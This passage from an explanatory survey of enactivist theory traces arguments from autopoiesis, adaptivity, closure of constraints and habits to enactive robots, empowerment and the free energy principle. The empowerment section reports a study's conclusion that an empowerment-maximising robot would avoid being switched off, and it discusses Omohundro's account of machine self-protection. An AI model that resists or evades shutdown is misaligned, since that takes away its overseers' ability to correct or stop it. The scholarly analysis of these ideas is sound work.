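The argument from self-production also has a gap when applied to animals such as dogs and people, whose concern for themselves is least in doubt. Weber and Varela hold that a multicellular organism is not itself a second-order autopoietic unit, because it does not construct itself in the way a cell does. They say it inherits its autonomy and sense-making through the organisation of its nervous system, but they leave the details to other works.

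### Di Paolo's objection

In *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005), Di Paolo accepted that self-production gives a system a norm but objected that the norm is all-or-nothing, because a system either keeps producing itself or stops. Someone who has stepped off a cliff is still alive halfway down, and their organs are still maintaining one another, so by this norm nothing is wrong until the impact. Likewise, a sick cell that keeps regenerating itself is doing no worse than a healthy one. To guide action, an evaluation has to reflect worsening conditions while the system can still respond to them.

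Di Paolo's remedy was adaptivity, a capacity to regulate one's own states and one's relation to the environment in at least some circumstances. His definition has two parts, which apply when the system is close enough to the edge of its viability set:

1. The system distinguishes tendencies that lead toward the edge from those that lead away from it, and acts on them accordingly.
2. As a consequence, tendencies toward the edge become tendencies away from it, or come closer to doing so, and this keeps the system from crossing.

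Suppose a cell survives as long as its internal salt level stays above 0 and below 10, in arbitrary units. The level starts at 5, and a leak raises it by 1 each minute. One cell can only tolerate the change, not regulate it. Another has a pump that starts when the level is at least 8 and rising, removes 1.5 each minute, and stops when the level is back at 5.

| Cell and length of leak | Start | 1 min | 2 min | 3 min | 4 min | 5 min | 6 min |
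|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pump, 4 minutes | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Pump, 4 minutes | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 7.5 | 6 | 5 |
| No pump, 6 minutes | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 (dies) | – |
| Pump, 6 minutes | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 7.5 | 7 | 6.5 |

Both cells survive the shorter leak. The cell without a pump ends at a salt level of 9, where one more minute of leaking would kill it, but by the norm of autopoiesis it is doing as well as it was at 5. The cell with a pump responds to the danger before it becomes fatal. Its pump would stay off if the level were 8 but already falling, so it reacts to the direction of change as well as the level. An observer could use a salt meter to check whether a cell "evaluates" in this sense.

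García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, reports that Di Paolo wanted to reach notions such as sense-making using purely descriptive language. On this approach, Weber and Varela's ideas provisionally identify what a theory has to explain. Adaptivity fits the approach well because its definition does not mention purpose or meaning.

But adaptivity does not follow from autopoiesis. The cell without a pump could produce itself as fully as the cell with one, so step 2 holds only for systems that are also adaptive. Adaptivity is not enough by itself either. If a flat battery counts as the edge, the delivery robot that recharges at 20 per cent detects a drift toward the edge and reverses it. Di Paolo therefore requires both that the system's self-production would break down at the edge and that the system can steer away from it.

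The pump also shows that a system's norm can differ from what the system acts on. The cell dies at 10, but the pump responds at 8, and a threshold of 7 or 9 would also have saved the cell. If a mutation moved the threshold to 12, the norm would be the same, but the pump would respond too late. Most people have no equivalent of the pump for carbon monoxide. What a system evaluates therefore depends on its mechanisms, which evolution or an engineer could have made differently. This counts against claim (3), that designers cannot choose what a self-maintaining system regulates. The viability set limits which thresholds will work, but designers can still choose among those.

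### Thompson's five steps from life to mind

Thompson (2004), in *Life and mind*, explicitly set out the whole argument in five steps. He started from Maturana's thesis that living is cognition and from Varela, who later preferred to say that living is sense-making. The steps mix definitions with claims that could turn out to be false.

| Step | Thompson's claim | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minimal life is autopoiesis: a boundary around a network of molecular reactions that regenerates itself and the boundary | A definition, which biologists can test against clear cases of life |
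| 2 | Autopoiesis gives rise to a self, in the form of a living body | Close to a definition if "self" means a bounded individual, substantive if it means a subject |
| 3 | A self brings with it a world, the domain of interactions proper to that self | Close to a definition if "world" means whatever can affect the individual, substantive if it means a meaningful world |
| 4 | The emergence of self and world is sense-making, because the organism's world has significance and attracts or repels it | Substantive |
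| 5 | Sense-making is cognition, in the minimal sense of viable perception and action | A definition, but one that assumes the organism perceives and acts |

Steps 2 and 3 are easy to accept in their weak senses, which even a soap bubble satisfies. It has a boundary, and some things affect it while others don't. But step 4 needs the strong senses, which follow only if a bounded individual is already a subject with a meaningful world. Adaptivity would help because it lets a system treat some changes as worse than others. The five steps don't include it, though Thompson later adopted it.

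Step 5 has a similar gap. Thompson again uses the example of the bacterium swimming toward sugar, which has receptors and flagella, but the first four steps don't require a cell to have either. The simulated cell of 1974 repairs its membrane without sensing or moving.

The philosopher Margaret Boden objected that the thesis confuses cognition with adaptation, and that the word "cognition" should be used more strictly. Thompson replied that adaptation, from the autopoietic perspective, is a background condition of all life. In his view, an organism is adapted as long as it keeps its autopoiesis going, and cognition is the sense-making that keeps it adapted. Thompson thus distinguishes the two terms, but he makes adaptation all-or-nothing, like the norm Di Paolo criticised, so he cannot explain how an organism registers that it is doing badly before it fails altogether.

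Thompson draws a more cautious conclusion than Weber and Varela. He took seriously the biologist Lynn Margulis's idea of "microbial consciousness", but still distinguished sense-making from consciousness. If he is right, and if caring about one's existence involves feeling anything, then the fourth step in Weber and Varela's argument does not follow from the third.

### A robot on a table

If every step in Thompson's argument from autopoiesis to cognition holds, then self-production is sufficient for cognition, but something else might be sufficient too. Claim (1), that genuine intelligence requires self-maintenance, also needs an argument that nothing else is sufficient.

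In their 2004 paper *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, Paul Bourgine and John Stewart argued that a system can be autopoietic without being cognitive, or cognitive without being autopoietic. A course abstract by Bourgine says that a system is cognitive if and only if its sensory inputs trigger actions "in a specific way, so as to satisfy a viability constraint". This definition does not require a system to produce its own parts. Bourgine and Stewart gave the example of a robot that keeps moving about on a table and avoids falling off by turning when its sensors detect the edge. The robot is cognitive but not autopoietic. They also described a mathematical model of a cell that maintains its own membrane but has no sensory inputs that trigger actions in the way the definition requires. The modelled cell is autopoietic but not cognitive. In their view, a living system has to be both.

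Michel Bitbol and Pier Luigi Luisi took a middle position in the same year. They counted metabolism as the lowest level of cognition, because an organism selects what it can take in and use from its surroundings. At a higher level, an organism changes its metabolism to cope with an unfamiliar molecule. They compared a microbe with a vesicle, a tiny membrane-bound sac, that takes up a ready-made precursor and turns it into more membrane. They concluded that the simplest autopoietic systems lack even the lowest level of cognition, and that autopoiesis is therefore necessary but not sufficient for life. Like Bourgine and Stewart, they held that autopoiesis can occur without cognition, but they stayed closer to Maturana and Varela by describing cognition in terms of metabolism.

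Enactivists reply that the robot's constraint matters only to the experimenter who imposed it. Bourgine and Stewart could just as well have required the robot to stay on the left half of the table. It would then turn back at an invisible line, and by their definition it would be just as cognitive, even though crossing the line would do it no harm.

This is a good reply to anyone who says that the robot has a stake in staying on the table. It is a weaker defence of claim (1), because the robot avoids the edge equally well whoever cares about the result. If the fall would smash the robot, the constraint would protect its existence, but an enactivist would still deny that the robot makes sense of its world, because it does not produce itself and would remain intact if it stopped. The enactivist case therefore depends on the prior view that only a precarious, self-producing system can have a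 stake in anything, rather than on the half-table example. That view leaves open how much a system without a stake could do.

### Circles and candle flames

Some of the strongest criticism came from people sympathetic to autopoiesis. Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, compared the enactivists' conclusions with those Maturana drew from the same premises. Both sides agree that an organism's sensing and moving form a loop through its surroundings. A bacterium's movement affects what it senses, which in turn affects how it moves. Thompson infers that the bacterium is directed toward a world. Maturana held that an organism in such a loop cannot distinguish inside from outside, and that the environment exists only for an observer.

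Villalobos and Ward agree with Maturana that the loop, unlike an arrow, has no beginning, end or direction. An observer who describes the bacterium's activity as aimed at the sugar has picked out one part of the loop as the target. The observer may have good reasons for doing so, but those reasons don't come from the loop itself.

An enactivist could answer that the loop is asymmetrical, because if it breaks, the bacterium eventually falls apart and the sugar does not. But the same is true of a candle flame, which was already a problem for Jonas's argument. Villalobos and Ward add that a flame interacts selectively with its surroundings, using oxygen but not argon, without seeking or valuing oxygen. The flame may also be part of a loop, since it changes the surrounding gases as they change it. Villalobos and Ward conclude that neither a closed loop nor selective interaction implies purpose,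 so enactivists have to explain why the two together would.

This is a serious objection to Weber and Varela and to Thompson's fourth step. It has less force against Di Paolo, because Villalobos and Ward expressly set adaptivity aside. A flame cannot detect that the wax is running low and burn more slowly to make it last. But an oil lamp could have a float that opens a valve when the fuel gets low and closes it when the level recovers. The lamp would then reverse a drift toward going out, and it would be just as odd to say that it cares about staying alight. An enactivist can reply that the flame did not produce the valve, but this reply depends on self-production again.

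Villalobos and Ward also question Thompson's contrast between self-determining systems, such as cells, and bank machines, which people control from outside. This contrast makes claim (3) attractive. But Maturana held that outside events only trigger changes in a system, and he applied this view to all physical systems, including tape recorders. If living things are self-determining only in this sense, they are no harder to control than tape recorders, because someone who understands their structure well enough can choose the trigger or change the structure.

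The conclusion of Villalobos and Ward is limited. They allow that talk of purpose in organisms may be justified on other grounds.

### Purpose from closure of constraints

The organisational account, developed by Matteo Mossio, Leonardo Bich, Alvaro Moreno and others, tries to provide such grounds. Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, agree that circular causation is not enough for purpose. They look for a special kind of circle, which they call closure of constraints. Bich (2024), in *Organisational teleology 2.0*, explains the idea in roughly these stages:

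1. A constraint is a structure that makes a process possible by limiting how it can turn out. A pipe channels water, and an enzyme catalyses a reaction. The process leaves the constraint unchanged for as long as the process lasts.
2. Over a longer time the constraint degrades, so some other process has to produce or repair it, and that process needs constraints of its own.
3. Closure occurs when the constraints in a system depend on one another in this way. If A is needed to produce B, B to produce C, and C to produce A, then the three together maintain the conditions for their own existence.

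A heart constrains the flow of blood, the blood supplies the body's tissues, and the body maintains the heart. The oil lamp has a constraint in its valve, but nothing in the lamp rebuilds the valve when it corrodes. The water cycle is circular but also lacks closure, because rain, rivers, sea and clouds are stages that water passes through rather than structures that build one another.

According to Mossio and Bich, a system with closure has an intrinsic purpose because its activity helps maintain the conditions on which its existence depends. Those conditions are its goal. A knife also has a goal, but that goal is not to keep the knife in existence. As García-Valdecasas recounts, Moreno and Mossio hold that one can legitimately explain why such a system exists by what it does. For example, a heart still exists now partly because of what it did a minute ago.

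Most philosophers who want to explain biological purpose scientifically appeal to natural selection instead. On their view, the heart is for pumping blood because ancestral hearts that pumped blood helped their owners survive and reproduce. Mossio and Bich object that selection presupposes organisms able to keep themselves alive. The two accounts differ on a cell that chemists had assembled from scratch. It would have no ancestors and so no purposes derived from selection, but on Mossio and Bich's account it would have an intrinsic purpose if its constraints were closed. They expect anything complex enough to achieve closure to be alive or at the edge of life, so on their account an artificial system could have purposes of its own if engineers came close to making it live.

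García-Valdecasas raises three objections to autopoietic and organisational accounts:

- Autocatalysis, in which the products of a reaction speed up the reaction, can meet the defining features of autopoiesis without having a purpose.
- Closure shows that the parts maintain one another, but it does not identify an ultimate beneficiary, for whose good they do so.
- Self-organising processes tend to use up energy and materials as fast as they can, which undermines the conditions they depend on. A theory of purpose has to explain how organisms resist this tendency.

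His preferred theory, teleodynamics, requires several self-organising processes that keep one another from running down. His objection about autocatalysis is the least damaging to Mossio and Bich, because they require more than a reaction that produces its own catalyst. But they left open whether whirlpools and similar patterns, which exist only while energy flows through them, might constrain themselves enough to meet their requirement.

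The objection about a beneficiary raises the main difficulty. Mossio and Bich describe a real difference between hearts and knives, and their use of "purpose" fits much of what biologists say about organisms. But applying the word here is partly a decision about how to use it. Someone could accept every fact about closure and still deny that the system acts for its own sake, holding that its activity merely has the effect of preserving it. A purpose of this kind also does not amount to caring, since the account does not require a system to feel or want anything. The account therefore supports a version of step 1 in Weber and Varela's argument and leaves the other three steps unproven.

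Bich now considers the original version too permissive, because it may attribute goals to ecosystems or whirlpools, and too narrow, because it overlooks how cells do different things at different times. For example, a cell makes more ATP, the molecule that carries its usable energy, when the supply runs low, and it does not produce all its possible proteins at once. Bich therefore adds regulatory control, which depends on constraints that respond to conditions and adjust other constraints. One example is a kinase, an enzyme that can switch other enzymes on or off when a signal molecule is present. He says closure gives a system goals that its parts serve, while adding regulation lets the system itself pursue them.

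The revision brings the organisational account close to Di Paolo's, since both now require a system to respond to its own condition as well as produce itself. It also has the same consequence for claim (2), which says that self-maintenance fixes what a system ultimately wants. What a cell pursues at a given moment depends on its regulators. Bich can still say that the cell's overall goal is to maintain itself, but this goal is a fact about how the cell's organisation persists. We cannot infer from it whether the cell would maintain itself or pursue the aim set by its regulators if the two conflicted.

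### The norms of habits

People often act against their own survival. A hunger striker refuses food for a political cause and may continue until death. If norms come only from metabolism, a hunger strike is a malfunction, although few kinds of behaviour are more clearly purposeful.

Barandiaran and Rama (2025), in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, find a second source of norms in behaviour. They start with sensorimotor schemes, which are reliable patterns of perceiving and acting, such as reaching for a cup. A habit tends to maintain itself because each repetition strengthens the nerves, muscles and surroundings that support it. They compare a single habit to a parasite. Habits form something like a self, with its own conditions of viability, only when many of them come to depend on one another. An action can then be good or bad for the whole network of habits, as food or heat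 can be good or bad for a cell.

Goals, on this account, are temporary patterns that organise the schemes beneath them. If someone wants coffee, the goal holds together walking to the kitchen, filling the kettle and looking for a clean cup, and then gives way to another goal. Barandiaran and Rama set three minimal requirements for behaviour to have a purpose:

1. The agent begins an action in relation to a goal.
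2. While acting, it compensates for disturbances or switches to another strategy.
3. It stops in a way that makes sense given the goal, by recognising success and moving on, or by abandoning the attempt coherently. If it has not succeeded, it may also persist.

The table robot partly meets the second requirement because it turns at the edge, but it has no goal that it could recognise as achieved.

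Barandiaran and Rama apply their account to a well-known infant mistake described by the psychologist Jean Piaget. An adult repeatedly hides a toy in place A, where the infant finds it. The adult then hides it in place B while the infant watches, but the infant reaches for A again. Barandiaran and Rama argue that the infant meets their requirements and that the error lies in a failure of coordination among its goals and schemes. This explains how behaviour can go wrong without endangering the body, as it does here, which is hard to explain in terms of survival alone.

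The account makes the strongest form of claim (2) less plausible. A smoker's habit sustains itself while damaging the lungs, and a hunger striker may preserve a way of life at the cost of life itself. Self-maintenance could still be the source of norms in both cases, but it would be the maintenance of a habit or a way of life, not simply of the organism. The account also allows other people considerable influence over what someone comes to want, since parents and teachers help to form children's habits without altering their metabolism.

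Barandiaran and Rama describe such a web of habits as analogous to biological organisation, but also as supported by it and contributing to it. They do not claim that the web could exist without a living body. The analogy does not settle whether this dependence is necessary or only a feature of animals. If a web of habits can have norms because its parts sustain one another, a machine with habits organised in that way might have norms too, even if people made and repaired its body.

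## 2000 to 2022: robots designed to have purposes of their own

Di Paolo built simulated robots with something like adaptivity five years before he defined it. In *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* (2000), he applied Ashby's idea of ultrastability to a puzzle about human vision. People who put on goggles that distort the visual field blunder about at first but eventually learn to get around. Natural selection can hardly have prepared anyone for such goggles, so Di Paolo took the recovery as a sign of a more general capacity of organisms. He looked for a simple mechanism that would give a robot the same capacity.

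### Robots with inverted vision

Each robot had a light sensor on the left and another on the right, and its task was to approach lights. The experiment went roughly as follows:

1. A light appeared, and the robot had some time to approach it. The light then vanished and another appeared some distance away, and so on until the end of the trial.
2. A network of artificial neurons steered the robot. Each neuron had a range within which its firing rate counted as neither too high nor too low. When the rate left this range, a rule changed the strengths of the neuron's incoming connections until the rate was back inside.
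3. An evolutionary algorithm bred the robots. Such an algorithm scores many variants, keeps the best and mutates them to produce the next generation. Here the scores rewarded both approaching lights and keeping the neurons within their ranges.
4. Di Paolo then swapped the left and right sensors of the evolved robots, which had never met this condition before.

*Enactive artificial intelligence* (Froese and Ziemke, 2009) describes how a robot with swapped sensors turned away from the lights, which drove its neurons out of their ranges, so the connections began to change. Some robots, though not all, eventually went back to approaching lights. The same mechanism also coped with several other disruptions the robots had never encountered. Ashby's homeostat had recovered from a reversed connection in a similar way, but it took its new settings from a table of random numbers, whereas the rule for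 changing the connections in Di Paolo's robots had evolved.

This rule does not refer to light, so recovery depends on evolution having favoured networks whose neurons stay in range while the robot approaches lights and leave it otherwise. Even then, a neuron can return to its range without the robot finding a light. Suppose a simplified neuron's activity is 0.6 times the light reaching the robot plus *v* times a steady signal of 0.5 from another neuron, and its range is 0.2 to 0.8. Near a light of strength 0.8, with *v* = 0, the activity is 0.48. If the robot turns away and the light drops to 0.1, the activity falls to 0.06 and the connections start to change. They may go on changing until the robot finds the light again. But *v* may rise to 0.3 first, which lifts the activity to 0.21 and ends the changes while the robot is still facing away from the light.

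Froese and Ziemke thought that designers could reduce this weakness but never remove it. In *Extended Homeostatic Adaptation* (2008), Iizuka and Di Paolo tried to reduce it by making the network's connections change when the network has no sensory input and would otherwise settle into a steady state.

A further objection is that the designer imposed the ranges. A neuron that fires too fast does the robot no harm, just as a magnet at 60° did the homeostat no harm. *Need is All You Need* (2022), a paper on homeostatic neural networks, describes this as homeostasis "from the outside-in". The designer picks arbitrary values, labels them homeostatic and instructs the system to keep them in range, but nothing the system does puts its own functioning at risk. The evolutionary algorithm did discard robots that scored badly, but the robots could not detect this.

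The objection is right about whose purposes the robots served, but it does not undermine the finding that they recovered. A robot with nothing at stake regained a skill after a disturbance that was not part of its evolution, while regulating a variable that somebody else had chosen. This is modest evidence against claim (1), that genuine intelligence requires self-maintenance, because the robot showed a kind of flexibility that enactivists associate with organisms. However, the task was very simple.

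*Enaction-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects instead that the inversion has no lasting effect on the robot. If someone swapped the sensors back, it argues, the network should in theory return to its original state, and the robot would have kept no knowledge for later use. That prediction is doubtful because many settings of the connections may work equally well for approaching lights, and the network could end up with any of them. But the design does lack a way to store the old solution in case the robot needs it again.

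### Habits in place of metabolism

Engineers did not know how to build a robot that produces its own body. In 2003 Di Paolo proposed getting around this problem by giving robots mechanisms "for acquiring a way of life, that is, with habits". Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) explain the reasoning in *The Problem of Meaning*. A habit maintains itself through repetition, and it is precarious because it dies out if the agent stops performing it. These are the two respects in which it resembles metabolism that matter most to enactivists. A robot with a network of habits would evaluate situations by whether they let its habits continue, so no designer would have to list in advance what is relevant to it.

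Suppose a cleaning robot strengthens whichever connections it uses and lets the others fade. If it happens to begin its first few rounds along the left wall, it may come to start there every time. A sofa against that wall is then bad for the habit, although it makes no difference to the robot's battery or motors. The designer chose the rule for strengthening connections, but not the left wall. It is less clear whether the sofa is also bad for the robot, because a single habit is too little to make up a self on Barandiaran and Rama's account, and the robot would work just as well if it lost this habit and acquired another.

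Iizuka and Di Paolo modelled preferences in a related way. Their simulated robot's neural connections stayed fixed while its neural activity was in either of two separate regions, and an evolutionary algorithm linked each region to a different light-seeking behaviour. They held that a preference is a constraint on behaviour that the behaviour in turn shapes, and that it has no location in the robot's architecture.

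Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007), in *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*, contrasted this robot with one that could give itself instructions. They used the second robot to warn against treating autonomy as a function that a designer can add, rather than as a property of how the whole system is organised.

They also pointed out that robotics had neglected what happens between goals. Most robots were either carrying out a task or recovering from a failure at it, whereas people often finish something and have no particular aim for a while. In one example, someone puts down a page and looks idly around the desk. A car horn makes the person look out of the window, see that the garden needs attention and decide to work on it. A minute earlier, the person would have ignored the horn. An account of where an agent's goals come from has to cover such moments as well as the pursuit of existing goals.

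Di Paolo and Iizuka considered neither robot autonomous. They regarded both as models, which can help explain a phenomenon without being instances of it. They wrote that a system's goals belong to its designer as long as the system is externally designed and cannot constitute itself. They held that artificial autonomy is still possible, because a designer could instead create the conditions in which an autonomous system forms itself.

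### Hunger and thirst as inputs

A more direct way to motivate a robot is to build in a value system, a component that signals how well or badly things are going. Froese and Ziemke gave the example of a robot by the Italian researcher Domenico Parisi, which had two extra inputs representing hunger and thirst. These inputs entered the network along with the sensor readings and helped determine how the robot moved.

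Froese and Ziemke agreed that the inputs affect the robot's behaviour but denied that they give it a motive. The network receives two numbers, and only an outside observer takes one of them to mean thirst. Adding these inputs makes the relation between sensors and motors more complicated without making the robot a different kind of system. They concluded that saying the robot drinks because it wants to is at best a metaphor. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had similarly argued that programmers cannot give meaning to a program made of meaningless facts by adding more facts about which ones are relevant.

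The point about labels is weaker than it seems. Signals in an animal's brain have no labels either, and what scientists call them does not affect whether the animal is thirsty. A signal is presumably a thirst signal because it rises as the body loses water and because the body will fail if the animal does not drink. An engineer could similarly connect Parisi's thirst input to a tank of coolant that the robot needs. Froese and Ziemke would then have to object, as enactivists do to the table robot, that a system has no stake in anything unless it produces itself.

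They also limited the criticism to researchers who want to model natural cognition, and allowed that the shortcoming might not matter to engineers. For example, a thirst module can keep a robot supplied with coolant whether or not the robot cares about running out.

### The hard problem of enactive AI

For artificial systems with goals of their own, Froese and Ziemke proposed two design principles:

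- **Identity.** The system itself has to produce what makes it a distinct system, at least "at some level of description". This is constitutive autonomy, which generalises autopoiesis beyond chemistry.
- **Regulation.** The system must actively regulate its sensing and moving in relation to a viability constraint. This is Di Paolo's adaptivity, restated as an instruction to engineers.

They held that sense-making requires both, and left open whether it requires anything more. Di Paolo's light-seekers meet the regulation principle only in a weak form, because their constraint came from outside. They do not meet the identity principle at all, since each is the same system whether running or switched off.

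Froese and Ziemke called the identity principle the "hard problem" of enactive AI because it appears to rule out both usual ways to make an autonomous robot. An engineer who designs a robot directly also specifies its identity. An evolutionary algorithm scores and selects individuals, so somebody has to specify, at least roughly, what an individual is before evolution can begin.

Roboticists normally make an agent and let its behaviour emerge from its interaction with its surroundings. Froese and Ziemke wanted them instead to make surroundings in which an agent emerges and then, through its own interactions, produces the desired kind of behaviour. Evolutionary robotics had already reduced the designer's influence, but Froese and Ziemke demanded "that the designer has no direct influence at all".

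A simulated cell by Takashi Ikegami and Keisuke Suzuki shows what this might involve. They started from the 1974 model by Varela, Maturana and Uribe and added three rules. Free links could slip into the membrane, links at right-angled corners could drop out of it, and bonded links could shift into neighbouring spaces as long as the membrane held together. Under these rules the cell drifts at random, but when there is more substrate on one side, the membrane breaks and mends more often on the other, so the cell moves toward the substrate. Round cells do this more efficiently than spiky ones.

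Froese and Ziemke regarded the cell as a minimal model of how a system's goals can be its own, because the cell's movement toward substrate emerged from new conditions and the programmers had not directly specified it. But the cell cannot detect that it is short of substrate, so it does not meet the regulation principle. They suggested letting the cell's own operations alter the rate at which links drop out, so that it could change its shape and therefore its speed. They reported that, as of 2009, nobody had created an artificial system that met both principles.

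The demand for no direct influence is also stricter than the identity principle requires. A chemist who assembled a living cell molecule by molecule would have influenced it as directly as possible, yet the cell would generate its own identity from then on. The principle concerns what keeps a system in existence, and that can be the system's own activity no matter who built it.

The phrase "at some level of description" raises a different difficulty, which Froese and Ziemke illustrated with EcoBot-II, a robot by Chris Melhuish and colleagues that gets its power from microbes digesting biomass. They denied that it has a metabolism, since it does not produce its own body. But if it could forage well enough, the microbes would power the foraging that kept them fed, and neither could last without the other. Froese and Ziemke suggested that the autonomous system would then be this pattern of activity,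 in which the robot merely took part. They admitted that nobody yet knew how to identify an autonomous system in such an abstract domain. Without that knowledge, engineers who aimed for constitutive autonomy outside chemistry could not tell whether they had succeeded.

They also expected a practical benefit from solving the hard problem. Ordinary homeostasis protects the variables it regulates but not the regulator itself. A thermostat can keep a room at 20 °C but cannot repair its own wiring. A self-producing system also maintains its regulator, so it should be more robust. Engineers had no such robot to test this prediction on, but it is the part of the enactive case that bears most directly on competence.

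### Empowerment

Guckelsberger and Salge, in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?* (2016), proposed a value that designers could build in and that might still count as the agent's own. Empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv had introduced in 2005, measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it later senses. For an agent in state *s*, the formula is:

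E(s) = max over p(a) of Σ p(a) p(s′|s,a) log₂ [ p(s′|s,a) / Σ p(â) p(s′|s,â) ]

Here p(s′|s,a) is the probability that the agent will sense s′ after taking action *a*. The outer sum runs over all actions and sensations. The sum in the denominator runs over all actions *â* and gives the probability of s′ when we do not know which action the agent took. The logarithm is large when a sensation is a good clue to the action that preceded it. The whole sum is the mutual information between action and sensation, in bits. The maximum over p(a) is the value of this information for the mixture of actions that makes it largest, which is the capacity of a communication channel from the agent's actions to its later sensations. This mixture serves only to measure the agent's potential influence, and the agent does not have to act according to it.

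For example, a robot on a three-by-three grid can move north, south, east or west, or stay put. It always senses which square it is on, and it doesn't move if it runs into a wall. From the centre, the five actions lead to five different squares. If each action has probability 1/5, every logarithm is log₂ (1 ÷ 1/5) = log₂ 5, so empowerment is about 2.32 bits. In a predictable world like this one, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different sensations the agent can bring about.

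| Robot's situation | Squares it could sense next | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| In the centre | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| In the middle of a side | 4 | 2 bits |
| In a corner | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| Switched off, on any square | 1 | 0 bits |

Unreliable actions lower empowerment. A robot that can only go left or right in a corridor has 1 bit of empowerment if it always goes the way it chooses. If a slippery floor sends it the wrong way one time in ten, this falls to about 0.53 bits. An agent that maximises empowerment tends to keep its options open, so on the grid it heads for the centre.

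Guckelsberger and Salge treated zero empowerment as the edge of an agent's viability. They argued that empowerment is a better indicator of viability than energy, because a switched-off robot may still have a full battery but cannot influence anything it senses. They concluded that a robot that maintains its empowerment would try to prevent anyone from shutting it down. For example, if a person by one corner of the grid switched off every robot that arrived there, moving to that corner would reduce the robot's empowerment to zero, so it would stay away.

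Omohundro argued that a machine protects itself because it needs to keep working toward some other goal. A robot that maximises empowerment would protect itself even without another goal, because being switched off reduces its empowerment to the lowest possible value. If a designer also gave the robot other goals that outweighed empowerment, it might accept being switched off.

Guckelsberger and Salge also claimed that a robot of this kind is autopoietic, because by keeping its empowerment above zero it preserves its ability to keep it there. This stretches the term a long way, since the robot on the grid keeps its options open without making or repairing any part of itself. They conceded that maximising empowerment does not make an agent's existence precarious, and that they were assuming a boundary between the agent and its world. They also equated zero empowerment with death, which is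 wrong for some living things. A patient under a general anaesthetic can neither act nor perceive, but the patient's cells go on producing themselves.

The proposal does better with Di Paolo's problem about norms, that self-production alone gives no basis for distinguishing a worse condition from a better one. Guckelsberger and Salge imagined an agent crossing a narrow bridge in a wind. The agent cannot be partly damaged, so it is either intact or lost. Suppose a gust has a 1 per cent chance of blowing it off if it walks in the middle and a 10 per cent chance near the edge. The agent is equally intact in both places, but near the edge it can expect to have less influence over its future. They concluded that adaptivity is extremely useful but not strictly necessary for sense-making.

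This works only if the agent looks far enough ahead. Suppose the grid has a charging dock in one corner, two moves from the centre, and every action, including staying put, uses one unit of charge. Because the formula above covers only the next move, the centre still scores 2.32 bits when the robot has one unit left, which is too little to reach the dock. Applying the formula to sequences of several moves solves this problem. In a simulation by Guckelsberger and Polani, agents that maximised empowerment survived even when energy was very scarce.

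Guckelsberger and Salge called empowerment intrinsic because it depends only on the agent's own actions and sensations, not on any task. They granted that it is not truly emergent when a designer builds it in, but considered it "sufficiently intrinsic" for Froese and Ziemke's purposes. The designer still chooses to use empowerment and decides over how many moves the robot calculates it.

Designers also decide what the robot can sense. If the robot on the grid could sense its row but not its column, every square in the middle row would have an empowerment of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, and the robot would no longer prefer the centre to the squares on either side. It would want something different even though the formula was the same. Evolution similarly shaped what animals want by giving them their senses, so a want may still be the agent's own even if something outside the agent shaped it in this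 way. But the designers' influence does count against claim (3), that designers cannot choose what a self-maintaining system regulates, at least if an agent that maximises empowerment could also be self-maintaining.

### The free energy principle

Kiverstein and colleagues looked for a mathematical description of an agent with self-sustaining habits in the free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed. The principle starts from the observation that anything that stays organised keeps to a limited set of states. Fish stay in water, and human bodies stay near 37 °C. The surprise of a sensation *o* is −log p(o), which is high when the sensation is improbable for that kind of system. A system usually cannot calculate its surprise, because it would have to consider every possible cause of the sensation, but it can calculate its free energy, F = −log p(o) + D. Here D is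 the mismatch between the system's internal estimate of the causes and the estimate that an exact calculation would give. D is never negative, so F is never less than the surprise, and keeping F low also keeps the surprise low. A system can lower F by revising its estimate, which Friston identifies with perception, or by acting to bring about more probable sensations, as a hungry animal does when it eats. Friston calls this second process active inference.

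In this framework an organism acts as if it expects to go on existing and seeks evidence that it will. The principle is too broad to establish self-concern, although it resembles a mathematical version of it. Two pendulums hanging from the same beam gradually start to swing together, and one can describe each as minimising free energy by inferring the motion of the other. Kiverstein and colleagues call this "mere" active inference. An organism, by contrast, chooses among sequences of actions according to the free energy it expects from each. It weighs the chance of reaching a preferred state against the chance of learning something about its surroundings.

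Kiverstein and colleagues' example of this "adaptive" active inference is a simulated bacterium by Alexander Tschantz and colleagues. It swims straight ahead when it expects to find more food that way, and tumbles when it expects to find more in a new direction. Kiverstein and colleagues propose that falling free energy is a sign to such an agent that it is doing well, and rising free energy a sign that it is doing badly. They conclude that the simulated bacterium has adaptivity.

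But the simulated bacterium prefers rising concentrations of food because the modellers made such sensations probable in its model of the world. If they had made falling concentrations probable instead, it would swim away from food and its free energy would still fall. The formalism describes how an agent pursues its preferred states but does not explain why those states are good for it, so the objection to Parisi's hunger input applies here too. Kiverstein and colleagues look to enactivism for that explanation. They also acknowledge that in most models of this kind, the modeller specifies the agent's possible actions in advance.

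Other enactivists doubt that the principle fits organisms at all. Di Paolo, Thompson and Randall Beer argued that a system that keeps returning to the same set of states keeps no trace of its history, whereas organisms change irreversibly, for example through metamorphosis or by learning skills. Miguel Aguilera and colleagues analyzed a simple class of systems mathematically and found that the principle requires the agent and its surroundings to influence each other symmetrically. On the enactive view, however, an agent must be able to regulate this exchange.

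Kiverstein and colleagues reply that the equations are idealisations, which a real organism can violate for a time and satisfy on average. They also expect agents that explore to move between temporary patterns of activity and so be shaped by their history, though they say nobody has yet built the formal models to show this. The appeal to averages is a weakness because they agree with their critics that adaptivity occurs at moments of critical change, which may be when the equations do not hold. A model that is accurate only in the long run could then omit the episodes in which an organism saves itself.

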